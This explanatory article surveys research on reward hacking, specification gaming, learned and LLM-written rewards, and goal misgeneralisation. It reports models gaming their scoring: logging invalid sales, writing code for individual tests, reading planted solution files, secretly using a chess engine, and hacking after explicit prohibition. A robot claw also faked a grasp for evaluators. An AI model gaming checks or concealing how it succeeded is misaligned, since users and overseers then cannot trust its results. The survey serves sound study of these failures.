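| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A, on time | 10 | 10 |
| B, late | 6 | 0 |
| C, never | 0 | 0 |

If these are the only policies, the pair is unhackable. The proxy gives B and C the same score, but it never ranks two policies in the wrong order.

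Suppose the agent can also toss a weighted coin at the start of each trip and follow A with probability 0.3 and C otherwise. This mixture has a true return and a proxy return of 3. Switching from B to the mixture raises the proxy return from 0 to 3 but cuts the true return from 6 to 3, so the pair is now hackable. The same happens with any probability of A between 0 and 0.6. Only giving B a proxy return of 6 prevents this, and the proxy then ranks every policy as the true reward does.

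Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose its actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove this restriction. Adding a shaping bonus computed from a potential preserves the ranking, but most other changes to a reward do not.

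If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies that differ in behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor treats all the policies alike. But a small change in the true reward can make such a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 per room is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the first two rooms scores 2 and cleaning only the third scores 1, although the first two are worth 2.5 to the owner and the third is worth 3.

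Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy doesn't necessarily lead to hacking, because their definition also covers pairs of policies that would never be compared in training. An agent learning to wash dishes won't come across a policy that solves climate change, so it does no harm if the dishwashing reward ranks that policy too low. The theorem therefore can't explain why some of the nine proxies did damage and others didn't, which depends partly on the policies an agent passes through as it learns.

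### Why the true return rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. Learning moves the frequencies in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest until one of them reaches a limit, such as zero, and learning has to change direction.

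A game with one state and three actions is enough to show the effect. At each step the agent idles, collects a coin or clears an obstacle from the road. The proxy rewards for these actions are 0, 2 and 1, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The agent starts by choosing at random.

| Stage | Idling | Coins | Obstacles | Proxy return per step | True return per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
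| No idling left | 0% | 67% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End of training | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the agent collects coins instead of idling, which raises both the proxy reward and the true return. Once it has stopped idling, it can collect more coins only by clearing fewer obstacles, and the true return falls back to where it started. A designer who looked at the agent halfway through training would have concluded that the proxy worked.

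In larger problems, learning meets many such limits, and each change of direction may start to lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with pairs of rewards drawn at random. The true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure doesn't measure how often a carefully designed reward would fail, but it shows that the effect doesn't require a game as unlucky as the one with the lagoon of reappearing targets.

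Their remedy is to stop training early. The designer must first set an upper limit on how far the proxy might be from the true reward, expressed as an angle θ between the two lists of weights (after removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies). Training stops when the gain in proxy return for a given change in behaviour falls below a threshold proportional to sin θ. In the coin game, the angle is 60 degrees and the threshold is about 1.73. Moving one unit of time from idling to coins raises the proxy return by 2, while moving it from obstacles to coins raises it by only 1, so training stops once the agent no longer idles, at the peak of the true return.

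This rule prevented the fall in every experiment. But it stops training as soon as the return could start to fall under any true reward within the angle, and the actual true reward is usually not the worst case. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true return, depending on the type of environment. The rule would make sense where a fall would be dangerous, but much less sense in an ordinary game.

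### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everybody drives normally. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy and the true reward be positively correlated in the situations that this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

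This standard is much less demanding than the one Skalse and colleagues set. In the coin game, with random play as the base policy, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5. The fully trained agent's true return is a quarter below its peak but equal to that of random play, so its behavior does not quite count as reward hacking.

A strong correlation between proxy and true returns gives little protection by itself. Pan and colleagues found that the two were usually still strongly correlated across the episodes of a fully trained agent, even when the agent had exploited the proxy. (The car on the slip road was the exception, with a negative correlation.) The correlation compares the good and bad episodes of one policy, so the designer can't use it to predict what would happen under a very different policy.

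Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when the agent visits situations that the base policy seldom reaches. Let μ(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The penalty grows with the *chi-squared divergence*

χ² = Σ μ_new(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

Suppose ordinary drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on a slip road, and a new policy spends 50% of its time there. That situation alone adds 0.5² / 0.01 = 25 to the sum. If the new policy spent 2% of its time there, that situation would add only 0.04.

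Developers of language models use a related penalty, but it compares the probabilities of actions rather than the situations they lead to. A car that brakes once and then waits may differ from an ordinary driver in only a few decisions, yet spend most of the episode somewhere an ordinary driver rarely stops. In tests on traffic, an epidemic, diabetes and a language model, penalizing differences in situations prevented reward hacking better than penalizing differences in actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the proxy return minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in the true return. The penalty can be smaller when the correlation is stronger. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses their definition but corrects the proxy itself using feedback.

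An agent that must stay close to ordinary behaviour can't depart far from it even when that would be an improvement. AlphaGo Zero could hardly have replaced human players' corner sequences under a strong penalty for unfamiliar positions. The guarantee of doing better than the base policy also means little if that policy is poor, since an agent can outperform a poor driver and still drive badly.

### Agents that read their instructions

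Many current agents are language models that receive a task in words and act by writing text, running programs or opening files. The tests described here don't train them on the task, so if a model exploits a loophole, the behaviour must come from its earlier training or from how it understands the instructions.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, put models into eight such situations. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty, and the checking program accepts any text in the right format. In two coding tasks, the model's program must pass several tests, one of which requires a wrong answer. All the leading models they tested exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most of the situations.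 Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

The most useful comparison is between models before and after *reasoning training*, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers, mainly to mathematics and coding problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models whose developers had published both versions. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. The smallest rise was in a model that had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of others. Averaged over models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding situations and by 43% in the rest.

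Part of this rise comes from greater competence, because before reasoning training some models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit anything, much like the early NetHack agents. Giving the same model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way exploited more at high effort than at low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them, and each model exploited less at high effort in at least one situation.

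*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) makes exploitation easier to count by planting loopholes in the games. Models play text versions of 21 games, such as Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and Battleship, with access to a small file system. Depending on the game, the files contain the solution, code that reveals a bug in the rules, or the opponent's private instructions, or they let the player insert text into the opponent's view of the game. The software records a hack whenever the model uses one of these loopholes. Each run consists of three games in a row, with the model remembering the earlier ones, and the hack rate is the share of runs with at least one hack.

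| Model | Average hack rate | Read the solution | Used the bug | Games won without hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 0% | 28% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 0% | 36% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 1.8% | 36% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.0% | 0% | 40% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 13.8% | 11% | 44% | 48.3% |
| o3 | 16.0% | 29.1% | 35% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 1.8% | 40% | 55.3% |
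| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 7.2% | 8% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 22.7% | 12% | 50% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.3% | 23.6% | 40% | 52.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 10% | 28% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 56.3% | 32% | 50.7% |

(The average gives equal weight to the four kinds of loophole.)

The figures for single loopholes are rough. Only five games have a bug, and each model played each one five times, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini in that column is about three runs. A weak player may also trigger a bug by mistake. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the altered program accepts a large disk on top of a smaller one, which a confused player might try.

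### Cheating or misunderstanding?

The car on the slip road learned to stop because stopping raised its reward in training. It never received any instructions, so it can't have misunderstood them. A language model does receive instructions, so the same outward behaviour may come from misunderstanding them.

In early 2025, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* reported that reasoning models such as o1-preview often hacked the game when told to beat a chess engine, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a later chess test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The instructions described the test as measuring "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. The model used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and did not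 mention the engine in its final answer.

Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't forbid tools or mention an engine. The model played five games without using the engine and lost them all. Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Three short definitions that mentioned reasoning each reduced it to zero, and one that mentioned only knowledge reduced it to three games in ten.

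The number of games is small, but a fall from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance. The model also accepted defeat even though the engine was still available and only a win scored. If only the score had driven its behaviour, it would have had the same reason to use the engine as before. GPT-6 Astra seems instead to have interpreted the original wording as allowing it to use its tools. Even so, the behaviour isn't harmless. In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long points out that users who need an AI system for practical work can't try dozens of wordings, and have to know beforehand that the system will do what they meant.

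If a model misbehaves because it misunderstood its instructions, clearer instructions should solve the problem, but they may not remove a habit learned from a training reward. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay from August 2026, distinguishes such habits, or "reflexes", from a flexible pursuit of reward that would adapt to new circumstances. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried explicit prohibitions in all eight of their situations. Telling models not to record invalid sales almost eliminated that behaviour, which suggests that the original instructions were ambiguous. Telling them not to write special code for individual tests had much less effect.

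Reasoning training had also raised the exploit rate most in those coding situations, so a habit from training is a plausible explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't confirm this without access to the training data. The models may have earned reward for similar exploits during training, or reasoning training may have taught them a general approach to problems that leads to exploits.

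Misunderstanding can't fully explain the hacking in the planted games either. The standard instructions didn't say whether a player could open other files, so reading a solution file might have seemed permissible. But when Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacking, the five models they tested still did it, though less often. Some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. And in a series of ten Wordle games, a model that had read the solution once almost always did so again, which is hard to explain as curiosity.

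### Do stronger models exploit less?

Some evidence suggests that more capable agents exploit a flawed reward less. GPT-5.4 had about half the average hack rate of o3, an older model from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won more games honestly than any other model in the table and had one of the lowest hack rates. This makes sense in at least some tasks, because an agent that can earn the intended reward has less to gain from a shortcut, as with the Minecraft agents that had learned to make real crafting tables.

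Across all twelve models, however, the better players hacked slightly more. The correlation between the average hack rate and the share of games won without hacking is about 0.3, or about 0.1 without Gemma 4 31B, by far the weakest player. GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won almost equally often, but GLM-5.1's hack rate was nearly three times as high. Developers' training choices probably matter more than skill, though neither study could vary those choices directly.

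Comparisons within one model or model family are better evidence because fewer other factors change. In these comparisons, reasoning training clearly raised the rate of exploitation, and longer reasoning raised it a little. The models tested have since been replaced by their developers. Hoang's test is more recent, but it covers only one model and one game.

A low hack rate may also mean only that the test was easy. Roth and colleagues made three of their games harder in steps, such as by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and most models hacked more as the difficulty rose. The same game is easier for a stronger model, so that model can appear less prone to hacking than a weaker one until it is given a task it can't do. A fairer comparison would adjust the difficulty for each model until all of them won equally often without hacking, and then count the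 hacks.

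## Can a reward be learned from people or written by a language model?

Most of the flawed rewards described so far were formulas written by hand. Researchers have tried to avoid this step by learning the reward from people's choices between video clips, inferring it from demonstrations or from the designer's own attempt at a reward, or having a language model write the reward code. These methods can save a lot of work, and some agents trained this way do better than agents trained on hand-written rewards. But each method still needs a person, a measurement or another model to judge success, and agents can exploit mistakes in that judgement too.

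### Choosing between two clips

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained agents by asking people to compare short videos. Their method uses a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how much reward each step deserves. Three processes run at the same time:

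1. The agent plays and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's predictions as its reward.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or skips the pair.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices collected so far.

To connect rewards with choices, Christiano and colleagues assume that a person is more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward:

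P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. Only the difference between them affects the prediction, as with Elo ratings in chess. If the reward model gives 1.5 to a clip of a car steering around a barrier and −0.5 to a clip of a car hitting it, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 88%. The error for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Here it is 0.13 if the person prefers the first clip and 2.13 if they prefer the second, so an unlikely choice changes the model much more. Christiano and colleagues also allow for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% to 84%.

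Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that people comparing two clips make the same choice whether the rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. If people always prefer the clip without a crash, their choices show that crashing is worse, but not how much worse. This matters because the size of a crash penalty determines which risks are worth taking.

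Adding the same number to every step's reward also doesn't change the formula's result, because both clips are equally long. But in a game that a crash can end early, that number can determine whether crashing is the best policy. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent, so it learned as if the game never stopped. They said they did this because an episode ending at a crash would have given the agent a hint about the task.

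The researchers hid each task's real reward from the agent and used it only to measure the result. In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the real reward. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one of the same kind trained on the score. An agent that moves at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. People preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing, so their choices worked like a shaping reward.

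The method is most useful when a task has no reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and it produced a much less elegant flip. Another agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with the other cars in Enduro instead of passing them, a behavior the game's score would not have taught it.

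### Mistakes in the judging

In this method, success is whatever looks good to a person in a clip of a second or two. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because the evaluators preferred clips that looked like a grasp and training made such behaviour more likely. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

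People can also see a clip correctly and still make choices that teach the agent the wrong behavior. Ibarz and colleagues had agents imitate an expert player on nine Atari games, then trained them with up to 6,800 comparisons. In most experiments, a program made the choices according to the game's score, so the researchers could compare its choices with people's. In three games, agents trained on human choices did clearly worse than those trained on the program's.

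In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring rooms full of traps, people marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the score. The agent became passive, like a car that stays parked because the crash penalty is too large. Labelling mistakes also contributed to the poor result in that game, where even a small share of wrong labels seriously harmed performance.

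The opposite happened in Seaquest, where the player's submarine has to surface for air. The program's choices included a small penalty for the end of the game. The agent never learned to surface, because the extra time it could spend shooting enemies was worth more than the penalty. Learned rewards evidently have the same problem with penalty size as hand-written ones.

Reward models can also learn on their own which events matter. In Enduro, the reward model failed to distinguish many clips whose scores differed by about a point, but it learned to recognise important events such as crashes. That was enough for the agent to play better than the human expert.

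### When people stop watching

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so the same rally went on endlessly. The clips all came from early in training, when the agent was still a beginner, so they covered only part of what a good player needs to know.

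A reward model that has seen skilled play can still train a new agent badly. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the end of their best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent didn't do significantly better in any game, and it did far worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model's error on its comparisons had been fairly close to the lowest possible.

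When people kept comparing clips during training, exploits didn't last. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips, and the new choices taught the reward model to score it lower. Ibarz and colleagues still saw temporary drops in the score, but they saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Continued comparison works as long as the evaluators can recognise an exploit, which the people judging the claw could not do.

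### How a small error leads to a bad policy

Fluri and colleagues proved in 2025 that a reward model's low error on its training data doesn't guarantee a good policy. For example, the policy may be bad if a delivery robot can drive on the road, wait, or cut across a pavement full of people, but its reward model learned from data in which the pavement hardly ever appears.

| Action | True reward | Predicted reward | Share of the data |
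|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on the road | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 39.9% |
| Cut across the pavement | −10 | 2 | 0.1% |

The predictions are perfect except on the pavement, where they are off by 12, so the average error is 0.001 × 12 = 0.012, which looks excellent. But an agent trained on these predictions cuts across the pavement every time and earns −10 instead of 1. The average weights each action by how often it occurs in the data, while the agent picks the action with the highest prediction, however rare it was.

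A low enough average error would prevent this. The agent is misled only if the prediction for the pavement is above 1, which requires an error of more than 11 there and so an average error of more than 0.011. But if the pavement made up a millionth of the data, an average error of just over 0.000011 would be enough. A designer therefore can't choose one error level that is safe for every set of data.

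Fresh comparisons help because they add the agent's new behaviour to the data. Another remedy, used by Laidlaw and colleagues, is to keep the agent's behaviour close to that in the data. They measure the gap with the chi-squared divergence, which would be 0.67 for a robot that always used the road and 999 for one that always used the pavement.

### Inferring the aim from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes demonstrations and looks for a reward that would make them the best behaviour, or close to it. For example, if drivers always change lanes well before a barrier, the learner can infer that being near a barrier lowers the reward. A common version assumes that people choose a route with a probability proportional to e raised to its total reward, the same idea used in the formula for comparing clips.

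Demonstrations define success by example, so somebody has to be able to perform the task. Christiano and colleagues note that this rules out many robots whose bodies are very unlike a human's. Demonstrations are also ambiguous, because several rewards can fit the same ones. For example, a reward of 0 for everything would make any driving optimal, including the demonstrated driving. The learner needs further assumptions to choose between the rewards that fit.

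Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to a reward that the designer has already written. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, so she writes a reward that covers the target, dirt and grass. The robot meets lava, which she never thought about. If it follows her reward literally, it may drive straight in, since nothing in the reward discourages it.

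Their method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she probably wrote a reward that works well in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × J)

J is the expected return, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

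If Alice loved grass, she probably would not have written a reward that keeps the robot off it, so the reward is good evidence that she doesn't. But the training environment contained no lava, so her reward would have worked equally well there whether she hated lava, loved it or didn't care. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the reward and has no reason to assume it is harmless.

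The robot still has to choose a route while uncertain about the value of a lava cell. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 to the reward and each move subtracts 1. The direct route takes 6 moves and crosses two lava cells, and the detour takes 10 moves. The robot considers three equally likely values for a lava cell.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
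|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −6 | 14 | 34 | 14 | −6 |
| Around it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that maximised average reward would still drive through the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour. They acknowledge that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

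"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on grid maps, with only dirt and grass around the target in training and 5% lava in the test. The robot using inverse reward design ended up in lava much less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each cell's appearance. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target, which misled the literal robot. The labels also made it harder for the robot using inverse reward design to find rewards that matched the intended behaviour and to judge how uncertain those rewards were.

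The method needs a description of the environment in which the designer developed the reward, and a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. It also assumes that the designer's reward works in that environment. It would probably not have helped in CoastRunners, because the lagoon with the reappearing targets was already part of the training course, and the robot would have treated circling there as evidence of what the designer wanted.

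### Rewards written as code

A language model can write a reward function in seconds, but the first attempt is often poor. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) refines the attempts by trial and error. It gives GPT-4 the environment's source code and a description of the task, but no existing reward. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and PPO trains a policy on each one that runs. A separate *fitness function* scores the trained policies, for instance by whether they complete the task. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function, with a record of how the fitness score and each term of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions. *Eureka* runs five searches of five rounds each, producing 400 reward functions per task.

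One of their examples is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object. The first version included a term that grew with the distance between the fingertips and the object, so it rewarded keeping away. A revision reversed this and added a penalty for turning faster than 0.5, but the penalty wrongly shrinks as the speed rises, from about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.001 at 1.5. A person can spot such an error by reading the code, which is an advantage over a neural network reward model. The search itself checks only whether the policy scores well on F, not whether a term makes sense.

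Eureka's rewards matched or beat the benchmarks' human-written rewards on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. The comparison partly favors Eureka, because F was used both to choose its winning reward and to measure the final result, but the PPO settings were tuned for the human-written rewards. Without the record of separate terms, Eureka's scores on one group of tasks were 28.6% lower on average. When the search started from a human-written reward, it improved on that reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them, which fits what Booth and colleagues saw in their design sessions.

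F still defines success, and it can miss things that people care about. In one experiment, a person replaced the automatic record with written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting agent was a little slower than the one from the ordinary search but had a safer, steadier gait, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

### Better searches, at a price

Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the round before, so a bad round can lose earlier progress. Two systems from 2026 keep more of the earlier rewards. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges all the reward functions in a tree. Its search extends branches that have scored well but also tries neglected ones, and the language model may alter a reward, combine it with strong ones from elsewhere in the tree or write a deliberately different one. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026)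 keeps the five best rewards. It instructs the language model to invent new terms, make cautious improvements or combine good rewards, and shifts the emphasis from invention to improvement as the search goes on.

Both teams report average scores on a scale where the human-written reward gets 1 and training directly on the task's own measure gets 0. The averages depend heavily on one task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm, because the human-written reward barely helps there. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, training with the human-written reward scored 0.11 and training on the task's own measure scored 0.04, so RF-Agent's 0.79 becomes (0.79 − 0.04) / (0.11 − 0.04) = 10.7 on this scale. The table also gives the averages without that task, calculated from the published scores.

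| Method | RF-Agent experiment, all 7 tasks | Without the cabinet | R²E experiment, all 6 tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | not tested | not tested | 2.49 | 1.36 |

(The RF-Agent experiment used GPT-4o and the R²E experiment used Qwen3-Max.)

The methods still rank in the same order, but the two newer ones improve on Eureka by much less than in the headline averages. Both also did better than Eureka on harder tasks that require two robot hands.

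The main drawback is the amount of training required. RF-Agent tried 80 reward functions for each task in the table and 512 for each two-handed task, and it had to train a policy for every one. Gao and colleagues name this as their method's main limitation. So much training is practical in a fast simulator but would be impractical for a robot that has to learn in the real world.

### Success in the wrong way

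A better search for a high score on F doesn't help if F leaves something out. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. Under the reward Eureka produced, the humanoid threw the package to the target. This was a success under F because the package had arrived.

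The RDA system uses a vision-language model (GPT-5) to split the instruction into smaller steps and describe what went wrong in videos of each trained agent. In one case, the humanoid was pushing the package with its chest. The model detected this and multiplied the reward for forward movement by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If either hand isn't touching the package, that value is 0 and the humanoid earns no reward for forward movement.

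On four whole-body tasks, including the package task, RDA averaged 0.70 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well the behaviour followed the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for human-written rewards. Its success rate was 42%, slightly below Eureka's. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the instruction-following scores were close, at 0.95 for RDA and 0.87 for Eureka. Each search on a whole-body task trained 40 policies for 10 million steps apiece.

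In this system, a model's judgment of a video replaces F as the test of success during the search. The final scores for following instructions also came from a model, GPT-4.1, based on five videos of each policy. Judging videos is a better test of gentle pushing than checking the package's final position. But the robot claw fooled people watching on a screen, and a similar trick could fool a model.

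### When the written hints do harm

Designers who can't do hundreds of training runs may ask a language model for one reward function and use it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested this with Claude Haiku on small MiniGrid tasks, where the agent already receives a reward for reaching the goal and the language model adds hints. In a second version, the language model could revise its hints up to three times after short training runs. The table gives average success rates over ten runs for four of the nine tasks.

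| Task | No hints | One attempt | With revisions | Hints written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap: get past lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms: find the goal | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| DoorKey: use a key to open a door | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor: find a key along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |

The hints helped most in tasks with clear stages, such as picking up a key. In the lava task, agents already succeeded fairly often without hints, and hints from a single attempt made their performance much worse.

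One failed reward for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forwards, so 50 steps earned as much as the highest possible reward for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. Other rewards failed because the language model had misunderstood the environment, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for the actions.

Before each revision, a program warned the language model of possible reward hacking if the average return with hints was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded. This check resembles Knox's advice to plot both totals, and it works only because the environment reports success separately. The warning could also be wrong. In a small repeat of the KeyCorridor experiment, with three runs per version, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched the warning off.

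The large gains from revision may be partly due to the better instructions that the revising model received from the start. In a fairer comparison, the model making a single attempt received the same description of the environment and list of common mistakes. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between revising and not revising was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Generating several reward functions and keeping the best was also competitive with revision.

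Hounwanou and colleagues propose turning the model's hints into a potential. This would have removed the incentive to walk in circles, but not the risk of slower learning. A potential also can't fix the task's own reward. In the NetHack task that counted a hallucinated Oracle as the real one, it would not have changed how policies ranked under that faulty check.

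## Does an agent pursue the reward it was trained on?

Even if a reward matches the designer's true objective in every training episode, the trained agent may do something else in a new situation. The common claim that a trained agent "maximises reward" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training makes behaviour that earned reward more likely | The return rises during training |
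| The trained agent acts as if it were maximising the reward | The return stays high in new situations where other goals would lead to different behaviour |
| The agent represents reward in some way and aims for it | Behaviour changes when only the agent's information about what earns reward changes |

Rising returns during training are common, but they provide little evidence about the other two claims. An agent with a different goal can earn just as much reward in training if both goals lead to the same behaviour there.

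### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the game with the buzzsaws, the agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin. In the original version, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character always starts at the far left of the level and the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when the coin is somewhere else.

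The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. In each training level, a coin that gave a reward of 10 lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin lay in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

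This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. A reward-hacking agent gets a high return for the wrong behaviour, but these agents scored badly even on the reward they were trained on. They also kept their skill, unlike the Pong agents that play worse when the opponent's paddle stops moving.

An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident, so the share of levels in which it gets the coin can hide the fact that it isn't pursuing it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a program that chose at random between "right", "right and up" and "right and down" got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one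 level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in full view behind it.

### Why the reward couldn't separate the two goals

Suppose the designers had given the reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end of the level instead of for getting the coin. Because the coin was always at the end, the agent would have received the same reward on the same step of every episode. The returns, advantages and updates would therefore have been identical, and with the same random numbers, training would have produced the same network. Longer training on the same levels couldn't have separated the two goals.

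Since the reward favours neither goal, which one the agent learns depends on which is easier for its network and learning algorithm to pick up. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. Running right is simple, and it works on every training level even if the agent can't recognise a coin.

If the coin is moved in a few training levels, an agent that always runs right gets less reward than one that always gets the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents ran past it much less often in the test, and randomising more levels reduced this further. Suppose an agent that always runs right gets half of the moved coins by accident. Its average return is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9, compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin. The difference is only 1%, but all of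 it comes from episodes in which the agent misses a coin, so the updates make running past coins less likely.

Agents can learn to go for coins without training on coins spread over the whole level. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also went for coins elsewhere.

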